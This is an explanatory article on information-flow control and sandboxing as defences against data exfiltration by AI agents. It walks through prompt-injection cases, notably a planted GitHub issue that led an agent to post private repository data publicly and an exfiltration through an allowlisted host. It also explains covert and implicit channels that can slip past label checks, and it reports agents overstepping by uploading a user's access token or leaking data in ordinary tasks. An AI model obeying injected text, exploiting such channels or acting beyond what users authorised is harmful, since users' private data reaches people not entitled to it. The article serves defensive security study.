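# Information-flow control and filesystem sandboxing against data exfiltration by AI agents

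## AI agents, secrets and the two defences

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, requesting actions from other programs and reading the results. People and companies now connect agents to email, source code, calendars and customer databases, and these agents can often also browse the web and send messages. They can therefore leak private data, either because an attacker manipulates them or because they make an error about what they may share. Two older computer security techniques address this problem. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before data leaves the system. Sandboxing uses the operating system to limit which files and network hosts a program can reach.

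### How an agent works

The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as read a file, run a command or send a message. The agent program carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

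Everything a tool returns is added to one growing prompt and stays there in later turns, at least until the agent program compresses the history to save space. A password that the model read early on is still in the prompt when it drafts an email much later. Because the output of one tool call can affect a later one, a secret can leak through a tool that never opened the file it came from.

Many agents can use a shell, the command line through which a user types instructions to the operating system. Coding agents need it to build and test software, and office agents increasingly use it to search files or convert PDFs. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh* that one command can load scripts and launch other programs, so a single tool call may perform many file and network operations. A check can inspect the recipient and body of an email before a tool sends it, but it can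 inspect only the text of a shell command, whose effects depend on what the command finds when it runs.

Other tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. A calendar, a company database or a design program can each sit behind an MCP server, a small program that offers its functions to any compatible agent. The project's July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. This wide use matters because a restriction on one kind of tool may not cover another. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

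### How secrets get out

The US standards agency NIST defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, adopts the same wording. The definition does not require intent to steal. For agents, it is useful to read it broadly, as the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it, because agents leak data both under attack and by accident.

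The attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the agent reads and the agent follows them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named it after SQL injection, in which a database executes text that should have been treated as data. Language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. But when a user asks for a summary of a web page, the request and the page reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the units of text it processes, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

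Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a case that researchers demonstrated in 2025 on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. A stranger opened an issue (a public bug report or request) in a public repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent working for a developer with access to both repositories handled the issue, and private data became public. Every tool worked as designed, and the developer's permissions covered each step.

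Secrets can also leak without an attacker, and such leaks may well be more common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. In one, the company's coding agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, while trying to share a script for debugging, the agent composed a command that would have posted the script to an outside service. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, in which the agent understood the goal but did something the user had not authorised. It distinguishes them from honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a private one.

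Two sets of tests suggest how often agents leak data by accident. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. They gave three agents 12 routine jobs, such as onboarding an employee or processing a refund, with no attacker present. None of the three was fully correct and fully safe across all the jobs. Agents often finished the work but mishandled data along the way, by looking up records they did not need or by telling the wrong person. The problem persists in newer models. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 96.9% of 936 ordinary tasks and leaked protected information in 45.0% of them on the first run. Over repeated runs, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose to 54.1%. Rates differed considerably between models and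 between the programs that ran them, but this rate is far too high to treat accidental leaks as a minor problem compared with attacks.

Data from ordinary use is harder to interpret. GitGuardian, which looks for leaked credentials, found secrets in 3.2% of public code contributions made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public contributions. The company cautions against blaming the tool for the difference.

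Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, several universities and others, goes further and treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. On that view, a defence should stop a forbidden transfer whatever prompted it.

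### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send that data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal the data. Users can easily combine them by accident because MCP encourages mixing tools from different sources, and an email account alone provides nearly all three. Any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even one that only loads an image.

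In 2025 Willison advised avoiding the combination altogether. He distrusted products that claimed to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. In later posts he argues that outside communication is usually the easiest capability to remove, and that removing it reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by restricting outbound requests. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out.

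The trifecta describes data theft but not accidental leaks. An agent that reads only trusted internal files can still send someone's salary to the wrong colleague, because an accidental leak requires only private data and a way to send it. The trifecta is also a coarse test, because it depends on which tools an agent has and not on what the agent has read so far.

### Asking for approval

Most products have relied on approval requests, which require a person to allow an action before the agent can take it. People are poor at judging these requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of them. In a later study summarised by Willison, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it.

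Anthropic's response is to have a second model judge each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, announces this "auto mode" as the standard setting on most plans. Anthropic estimates that it would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such judge could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step. Anthropic reported that an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, mostly because it detected the danger but then inferred too much from something the user had said.

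A model that judges well is an improvement on a tired human, but its judgement can still go wrong in ways that nobody can list in advance. Labels and sandboxes apply fixed rules instead of relying on judgement.

### Labels and sandboxes

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trusted. Microsoft describes information-flow control as labelling each piece of data as it comes in, carrying the labels to anything derived from it, and checking them before each tool call. Data derived from several sources takes on the restrictions of all of them, a rule known as the join.

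Microsoft's example is an office worker, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so the check blocks an automatic reply to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco in on her message, the check would allow the same reply. In the GitHub case, the check would block a public post once the agent had read both a stranger's issue and private code, but would not interfere while the agent worked only on public material.

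Whether an action is allowed depends on the agent's context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far. The method has to be this cautious because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a prompt a model used to produce a given sentence. The mathematics behind the join supports strong guarantees, but the method refuses some actions needlessly.

A sandbox instead uses the operating system to limit which files and network destinations a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code. Commands may change files only in the current working directory. Their network traffic must pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist (a fixed list of permitted hosts). The same limits apply to any script or program that a command starts. Anthropic stresses that file and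 network limits are both necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out a private key it had read, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox by tampering with files. In the company's own use, sandboxing cut approval requests by 84%.

That figure measures convenience and is little evidence of how many leaks the sandbox would stop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that any sandbox depends on all relevant effects passing through it. The effects of an MCP tool that runs outside the sandbox do not pass through it.

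### The same address, with and without a secret

Suppose an agent has to compare a confidential design document with published research. It fetches a paper from a public website, which is harmless. Later it fetches another page from the same site, using an address that contains a sentence from the design document, perhaps as a search term. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a request sends the site the full address and that websites commonly log the addresses they receive, so anyone who reads the logs can read the sentence.

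An allowlist of hosts cannot distinguish the two requests, because both go to the same host. Kim and colleagues conclude that such a list is either insecure or too restrictive. A label check can distinguish the requests, but with limited precision.

| Request | Allowlist that includes the site | Allowlist that omits the site | Check on the context label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public paper, before the agent reads the design document | Goes through | Fails | Goes through |
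| An address containing a sentence from the document | Goes through, and the secret leaks | Fails | Stops, or waits for the user's approval |
| A public paper, after the agent reads the document | Goes through | Fails | Stops, or waits for approval, though harmless |

The last row shows a drawback of the label check's caution. Once the document is in the prompt, the check must treat any address the model writes as if it might contain some of the document. An agent can avoid the problem by collecting its papers before opening the document, so the order of the work matters for a label check but not for an allowlist.

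Willison reports that in January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the weakness of host lists by getting files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork through a host on the product's own allowlist. OpenAI adds that such lists are unreliable because reputable sites often redirect visitors elsewhere. Its products check whether the exact address already appears in an index of the public web, compiled without access to any user's conversations. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. If the address isn't in the index, the agent must try another route or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the wider aim as detecting when something learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. This is similar to a label check, but without labels on the data.

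The two defences are better treated as layers than as alternatives. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a sandbox controls whether an agent can access something, and information-flow control constrains what happens to it afterwards.

### What the evidence can show

Claims about these defences rest on different kinds of support. A theoretical result can establish that no forbidden transfer occurs under any possible attack, provided that the labels are correct, every route out has a check, and the checking software itself works. It does not establish that a given product meets those conditions. Published designs show that a defence can be built, and often how much of it remains unbuilt. For instance, the label support that Microsoft and GitHub added to the GitHub Copilot command-line agent was experimental and enforced policies only for selected tools from one MCP server.

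Product documentation is the best source on what a vendor intends a boundary to cover, and sometimes on what it leaves out, as with Codex and MCP tools. It cannot show that the boundary works, though incident reports can show that one failed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and traces each to security principles that the product failed to enforce. One well-documented case can refute a claim that a defence is complete, but a collection of cases does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many leaks went unnoticed.

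Controlled experiments do give rates for the tasks, models and attacks that the experimenters chose, but these rates are easy to misread. An agent that breaks down before it reaches the risky step will look safe, so Baek and colleagues separately count the safety criteria that never came into play. One run per task can also make an agent look safer than it is, as the rise over repeated runs in *AgentCIScope* shows. When secrets pass through several tools, the final answer may look clean even though the agent has emailed a password to the wrong person. Baek and colleagues therefore had their judging model review the whole record of tool calls, including the text of each outgoing message.

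## What label tracking can guarantee in theory

The theory of label tracking is about fifty years old and grew out of a problem much like the one AI agents pose. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without letting the program pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson (1973) named this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He pointed out that a customer who gets wrong results has evidence of the fault, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

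Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data. It could keep the data until the program's owner next ran it, write the data to a file or send it in a message. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, in the locks on shared files, or in the load it put on the machine, which another program could detect as a slowdown. He called the bill a legitimate channel, because the owner has to receive one, and the load a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. He classed the rest as storage channels.

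Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Restricting an agent's own commands therefore achieves little if the agent can hand a secret to an unrestricted tool server. Lampson also suggested that the operating system could close covert channels by disguising a program's behaviour, for instance by slowing it down. An option with less overhead was to accept some leakage and limit how much the channels could carry.

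### Labels and their order

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed a more flexible approach that labels each piece of data and specifies where data with that label may go. A program can then keep or share harmless information while the system restricts the rest.

In current notation, A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. This relation must be transitive, so if A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise a program could send data from A to C through B even when the direct flow is forbidden. Every pair of labels also needs a join, written A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label to which both may flow. Labels with this order and join form a lattice.

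Denning showed that because permitted flows are transitive, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure. A checker can therefore examine a chain of tool calls one call at a time, without predicting later calls, as long as the labels stay attached to the data between calls.

The simplest lattices have two labels. For confidentiality, public ⊑ secret means that public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one. For integrity, the order is trusted ⊑ untrusted. Untrusted is the more restrictive label because untrusted data must stay out of places that require trust, while trusted data may go anywhere. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Microsoft's FIDES system, pairs the two kinds of label. The least restrictive pair is (trusted, public) and the most restrictive is (untrusted,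 secret).

A confidentiality label can also be a list of the people who may read the data. A shorter list is more restrictive, so the join of two lists is their intersection, the people who appear on both. In Microsoft's example of Alex's inbox, the labels on Priya's and Marco's emails combine as follows:

{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the agent must ask before sending him its summary. The calculation uses only the labels, so this is true whether or not the summary mentions sales.

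An integrity label can also be a list of the people who may have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union, since anyone who contributed to either source may have influenced the result.

### Rules for sending data

Labels have no effect unless a rule uses them. Costa and colleagues describe two rules that a checker can apply just before a tool call.

The integrity rule allows a consequential call, such as sending an email or making a payment, only if the choice of tool and all its arguments have a trusted label. This blocks prompt injection because injected text arrives with an untrusted label. The rule also forbids the model from emailing anyone once it has read a stranger's text, even if the message is harmless.

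The confidentiality rule allows a call to send data only if everyone who can read the destination is also on the data's list of readers. The rule therefore forbids the reply to Marco. It limits the damage from prompt injection by ensuring that no forbidden reader receives the data. On its own, it does not prevent prompt injection, since an attacker could still make the agent send a misleading message to people who are allowed to read everything in it.

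Declassification lets people share data more widely than its label allows, which they sometimes have good reasons to do. Robust declassification permits this only when untrusted data cannot have influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues observe that enforcing the integrity rule without the confidentiality rule is one form of robust declassification. Microsoft has published another form, a policy for messages to channels in its Teams chat program. The policy allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, the system prompts the user and names the people who would gain access.

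The table compares these rules for a message that carries the agent's context label.

| What the agent has read | Integrity rule | Confidentiality rule | Both rules | Microsoft's Teams policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data that all recipients may read | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Trusted data that some recipients may not read | Allows | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Some untrusted data, all of which recipients may read | Refuses | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
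| Some untrusted data, and some that recipients may not read | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Asks the user |

The GitHub attack belongs in the bottom row, where every rule intervenes. The second row shows that robust declassification offers little protection against accidents. Costa and colleagues reason that a release in a trusted context can be presumed intentional, but they also note that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trusted. If Alex's company treated internal email as trusted, a policy like the one for Teams would let the agent send Marco the figures without asking anyone, and only the confidentiality rule would prevent that mistake.

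### Label creep

In an ordinary program, a tracker can identify which variables each line reads. Nobody can yet reliably identify which parts of its context a language model used for a response, so Costa and colleagues give each response the label of the whole context, including the tool descriptions. Kim and colleagues treat shell commands similarly, giving one label to everything that runs inside a command.

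This is safe, but the label can only become more restrictive. In *APPA* (2026), another design for agents, each new input shrinks the list of readers or leaves it unchanged, and the level of trust is the lowest of any input so far. Suppose Alex's agent begins the day with a trusted context that anyone may read. Reading the two emails limits the readers to Alex alone, and visiting a public website then makes the context untrusted. After that, the two rules together block every message to anyone else, even a lunch invitation.

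This is label creep, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls "label explosion". When every piece of data has the most restrictive label, the labels no longer distinguish anything. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test how much system design could reduce the problem. They varied the number of agents, their kinds and how they were connected. Some designs lost less useful work than others, but design alone could not fully prevent the loss. They conclude that practical systems also need ways to declassify data.

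Tests with real models suggest that the loss can be large. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran agents under an existing label-tracking library whose current label rises with each read. They simulated the worst case by making a compromised sub-agent carry out the attacker's instructions directly. With label rules on, no injection succeeded against any of the four models. But Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 312 of 735 tasks under attack, compared with 557 when the rules were off. Zhou and colleagues still see a use for such a strict filter because it misses no violation of the policy it enforces, so people need to review only the calls it refuses.

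Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce label creep, and each has a cost.

A system can label separate messages, fields or websites instead of the whole context. FIDES, for instance, can store a restricted tool result outside the prompt and give the model a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the result, so the context's label doesn't change.

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed series of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data contained. An agent that never looks at hidden data can complete only tasks of this kind. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails requests a meeting is not, because the agent has to learn something from the emails before it can choose its next step. Zhou and colleagues partly overcome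 this limit with a sub-agent that reads the restricted data under its own rising label and returns a sealed result. The sub-agent can keep using any tools that its label still permits.

Finer labels also take work to set up. Microsoft's experimental gateway for MCP servers needs a description of each tool's output, a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and a policy. An error in any of these could undermine the guarantee. It is also unclear where to draw the boundaries between labels within a prompt, because the model's input tokens do not divide neatly by source.

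**Quantitative labels.** A system can record how much a piece of data could have influenced a result, as well as whether it could have. Costa and colleagues do this by adding a value's type to its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, a choice from a fixed list can carry a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy could then let an untrusted email determine whether the agent creates a calendar event, because one bit is too little to hold an injected instruction. *L3M* (2026) states the general limit for a proposed extension to its agent system, which is that a choice among N options reveals at most log₂ N bits, however much private data the chooser has read.

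This is Lampson's idea of limiting a channel's capacity, and the limit applies to each use of the channel. A choice among 256 options reveals at most eight bits, but sixteen such choices could convey an entire 128-bit encryption key. A system that caps each answer must therefore also keep a running total. *L3M* proposes to do this by counting information wherever it enters or leaves an agent's state.

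Other proposals estimate influence inside the model. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to the internal representation of a passage shift the probabilities of the model's output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label as it passes from one piece of data to another. Both could let many harmless actions through, but someone has to choose the threshold at which the system intervenes. A confidence score is also weaker evidence than a count of possible answers, because a real leak may get a low score.

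**Dropping inputs that did not matter.** Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method by Siddiqui and others that finds the messages that influenced a response, generates the response again from those messages alone, and gives the new response only their labels. The new response is about as useful as the original. The method requires extra computation, and the system must look at all the messages to decide which to keep, so that choice may depend on a discarded secret. Generating the response again is still important because if a system kept the original response and just removed the labels of inputs it judged irrelevant, any mistake in that judgement could release secret data under a public label.

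### Leaks through decisions

So far the labels have followed data from one place to another. Denning called this explicit flow and distinguished it from implicit flow, in which information escapes through a decision. Her example is the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0", where b starts with a nonzero value. Anyone who later checks b learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran, because an unchanged b means that a was not 0.

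The usual remedy is to label the program's current position as well as its data. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, the position is labeled secret, and so is everything the program writes there. *SPA* (2026) applies this to an agent's plan by joining the label of the current position with the labels of each step's inputs.

That is sufficient when every storage location has a fixed label. It fails when labels change during the run, as a short program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton demonstrates. The variable a is secret, while b and c start out false and public. The program has two instructions:

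1. If a is false, set c to true.
2. If c is false, set b to true.

If a is true, the first instruction does nothing, so c remains false and public. The second instruction then sets b to true, and b keeps its public label because the decision depended only on c, which is public. If a is false, the first instruction sets c to true and gives it a secret label. The second instruction then does nothing, so b remains false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a, with a public label. The secret leaks because the tracker raises c's label only when the assignment to c runs, so c stays public when the assignment is skipped, even though its value then reveals that a is true.

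Denning noted that the leak persists if the two instructions belong to separate programs that run one after the other, because the system discards the first program's position label when that program ends. An agent that passes data between tools could leak data the same way if each tool starts with a fresh label for its decisions.

**Noninterference** rules out both kinds of flow. If a system satisfies it, two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets look identical to an outsider. An early form of the idea appears in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977), which describes a check a compiler could use to prove that a program's public results do not depend on confidential input.

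**Explicit secrecy** is weaker, and it is the property that Costa and colleagues establish for FIDES. They take the sequence of actions from an actual run and treat it as a function g that changes the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data which agree on everything public, written d₁ =_L d₂. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

The definition requires this particular sequence of actions to have the same public effect whatever the secrets are. It does not cover whether a different secret would have led the agent to take different actions.

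Suppose an agent reads a medical record and then sends one of two fixed messages, "yes" or "no", depending on the diagnosis. Neither message contains text copied from the record, so each run satisfies explicit secrecy. The system still violates noninterference, because the recipient learns something about the diagnosis from which message arrives. In practice, a check on the context label would usually block both messages, since any text the agent writes after reading the record is treated as secret. The agent can still leak information through calls that have no argument to check but whose effects outsiders can see.

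### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, criticise the FIDES guarantee because it ignores what an outsider can infer from which actions the agent takes. They add that such leaks can be efficient when data easily becomes control, as it does when an agent acts on what it reads. The FIDES proof also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, and it covers one form of agent loop. They also argue that the exception for small values is hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at a single run cannot tell an intended release from a leak. FIDES's own tests did not use that exception.

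Their most concrete examples come from CaMeL, an earlier design in which a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. They found that CaMeL had the flaw in Fenton's example, because it raised a variable's label only on the branch that the program took. They also found a leak outside the interpreter, in an ordinary loop that retried failed programs without tracking labels. Whether a policy stops an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. CaMeL's designers knew that retries began with clean labels, and they censored the error messages to reduce the risk, but they had no formal guarantee. Denning described a similar danger in 1976, warning that a program could communicate a secret number by deliberately causing that many security violations.

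Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for building agents. It is based on the lambda calculus, a mathematical model of computation built from functions. Programs can send prompts to a model, start a separate conversation, clear a conversation and run code the model writes. Every value and conversation has a label, and generated code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If a secret determines whether the program adds a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run.

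Stopping a program can itself reveal information, since an observer may notice that no result arrived. A model's output is also partly random, so the same input can lead to different results. The theorem accounts for both by representing a program's behaviour as a list of possible results with their probabilities. These may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program never produces a result.

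Two inputs that differ only in their secrets produce two lists of probabilities, μ and ν, for the publicly visible results. Each list adds up to at most 1. The theorem guarantees that μ and ν are compatible, meaning that there is a third list ω, also adding up to at most 1, that gives every result at least as much probability as both μ and ν do.

For example, suppose one secret leads to result A 50% of the time and result B 40% of the time, another leads to A 40% and B 50%, and the run fails to finish the other 10% of the time in both cases. A list that gives A and B 50% each covers both sets of chances, so they are compatible. Now suppose the program always finishes, and the chances of A and B are 60% and 40% with one secret but 40% and 60% with the other. A covering list would need 60% for each result, or 120% in total, so no such list exists and the theorem rules this program out.

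If a program always finishes, compatible probabilities must be identical, and the theorem amounts to full noninterference. Otherwise the leak has a limit:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν))

The left side is half the total difference in probability across all visible results q. On the right, div is the chance that a run does not finish. In the first example above, both sides equal 10%. Garby and colleagues call the property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It is termination-insensitive because it lets a secret affect whether a run finishes.

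The proof constructs a suitable ω using a modified version of the language that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes secret and substitutes an empty value. This version behaves identically for both secrets because it never uses them. It also gives every visible result at least as much probability as the original program does, so its results provide the covering list.

The theorem applies to every program in the language, including agents that generate and run their own code. A second version covers endorsement, in which a program deliberately relabels untrusted data as trusted. It shows that secrets remain protected under the same conditions, whatever the untrusted data contains and however the program endorses it. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified both theorems for the interpreter that actually runs the agents.

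### What the theorems leave out

The LLMbda guarantee still permits a leak through runs that stop, and repetition could make that leak serious. Garby and colleagues address this in their test agent by keeping the retry loop inside the language. The agent first tests its program in an artificial world, where failures reveal nothing about real data, and uses the real tools only once the program works.

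The theorem also assumes that all data sources and tools are part of the program, so the proof does not cover the behaviour of external ones, such as a real email server or MCP tool. Someone must still label each source correctly and put checks on every tool that can release data. Once a program endorses untrusted data, the integrity checks no longer protect against that data.

Their tests on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted injections, show how this last limit matters. The attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the file because the task required it to. Without endorsement, the checks blocked this attack, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks (30 of 48 instead of 36 with the model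 Qwen3.7-plus). Labels can show that the payment details came from an untrusted file, but not whether the user would approve of that particular payment.

FIDES aims for explicit secrecy rather than full noninterference. Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would be "too restrictive", because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after a call that might have read a secret. They accept that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls could infer limited information from the agent's decisions. They describe explicit secrecy as a practical compromise and point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones, rely on it too.

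That is a reasonable defence for many agents, particularly if the integrity rule is also in force. To extract a long secret through an agent's decisions, an attacker has to influence them, and the integrity rule prevents untrusted text from triggering consequential calls. But the protection depends on which calls count as consequential. If a designer exempts web requests because they only read data, an attacker may be able to steer them. The LLMbda tests do not show whether full noninterference is too restrictive, because the exception that made more tasks possible relaxed integrity, while Costa and colleagues' objection concerns confidentiality.

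Neither guarantee covers most of what Lampson called covert channels. Denning excluded them from her model, and Costa and colleagues exclude the timing and size of network messages. The LLMbda theorem covers the results of a run but does not model its duration. Someone who can watch an agent's network traffic may therefore learn something from when it contacts a server, even if every label is correct and every check works.

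## Trust labels on the fields of an outgoing message

The theorems about label tracking assume that labels stay with the data. But an agent's tools often run as separate programs, sometimes on another company's servers, and a label that exists only inside the agent program does not reach them. Microsoft has published a prototype that writes the labels into the Model Context Protocol messages between agent and tool.

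### Labels inside a tool call

An MCP tool call is a structured message with named fields. A call that posts to Microsoft Teams has fields for the team, the channel, the text and the text's format. Clients and servers can also add extra information in an optional field named `_meta`. Microsoft's prototype puts labels in this field, in both the call and the result. Software that does not support the labels can ignore them, so existing clients and servers keep working. A tool that supports them can label its result based on what happened during the call, including which outside sources it used.

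Each label has a path, written in the standard notation JSONPath, that identifies the part of the message it covers. In Microsoft's example, an agent is about to post a message to a channel, saying that the company will announce a new model on Friday. The path `$` stands for the whole call, and `$.arguments.content` stands for the text of the post. The call has two explicit labels, and the other fields inherit theirs.

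| Part of the call | Integrity | Who may read it | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole call | Untrusted | Everyone | Explicit |
| Text of the post | Trusted | Two named users | Explicit |
| Team, channel and format | Untrusted | Everyone | Inherited from the whole call |

A container's label applies to any field inside it that has no label of its own, and a container without a label takes one from its fields. If a server labels each email in a list but not the list itself, then under the usual join one untrusted email makes the whole list untrusted. The Teams call has an explicit public label, which it keeps even though only two people may read the text inside it. A policy that checked only the call's label would miss that restriction.

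In FIDES, an untrusted, public call can contain trusted, restricted text. This can happen when the model chooses the channel after reading something untrusted, but the text is a result that keeps its own label because FIDES has stored it outside the prompt.

### The Teams policy

A server can publish a policy for each tool in `_meta`, next to the tool's description. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego, a language for writing access rules. Before a tool call goes out, a policy engine applies the rules to the call and its labels and decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask a person. Microsoft added two functions to Rego. One finds the label that applies to a field, even if the field inherits it. The other fetches facts that the call does not contain, such as who belongs to a channel. It is allowed to use only read-only tools that stay within a closed set of data, so the check itself is unlikely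 to leak anything.

The Teams policy first checks the integrity label of the whole call. It allows a trusted call regardless of who is in the channel, which is a form of robust declassification. The call in the example is untrusted, so the policy fetches the set of channel members, M, and removes the permitted readers of the text, R. Any remaining members would see text they are not permitted to read.

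Suppose that R = {Ana, Ben}. If Ana and Ben are the only members of the channel, nobody is left over and the call goes through:

M \ R = {Ana, Ben} \ {Ana, Ben} = ∅

If Chloe is also a member, the result is different:

M \ R = {Ana, Ben, Chloe} \ {Ana, Ben} = {Chloe}

The user then sees a request that names Chloe as the person who would gain access, and decides whether to send the message. This request is more specific than the general approval requests that people tend to accept without much thought. Permitted readers who are not in the channel do not affect the policy's result. If the policy cannot reach either result, it refuses the call.

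The policy uses the text's reader list but not its integrity label. Trusted text can still reach the wrong people if an attacker influences the choice of channel, so the integrity label on the call is the one that matters.

A separate label on the text also avoids some needless questions. Suppose the agent had earlier read a file that only Ana may open. A check on the context label alone would reduce R to {Ana} and trigger a question about Ben, even if the text came from somewhere else. With its own label, the text keeps both Ana and Ben as allowed readers. This doesn't help if the model writes the text after reading the file, because the text then takes the context label.

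Microsoft suggests that designers treat less obvious exits for data the same way. For instance, if a chat window displays a link to a host outside the allowlist, they can count that link as a publicly readable channel.

### The GitHub issue leak

The attack on GitHub users shows what can happen without such a check. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, demonstrates the attack with Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, connected to GitHub's MCP server. The test user had a public repository and several private ones. Anyone could open an issue in the public repository, and the researchers planted instructions in an issue there.

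The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, read the planted text, fetched material from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, planned move to South America and salary. In Microsoft's version, the private data ends up in a public comment instead.

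Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code and argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. Nothing separated two repositories that the same user had permission to open. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would stop the attack but also prevent harmless work across two public repositories.

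Labels allow a narrower rule that doesn't restrict work on public repositories. Once the agent has read both the stranger's issue and the private files, in either order, its context is untrusted and private. Microsoft's policy forbids an agent with such a context from posting anywhere public, which blocks the comment.

Like the Teams policy, this rule does not stop accidental leaks from a trusted context. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives an example with stricter rules, in which an issue contains instructions for an agent to publish a file of credentials. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software refuses the call once the agent has read the private file, even if the context is trusted. Under a separate rule, the software refuses any call to the file-writing tool from an untrusted context.

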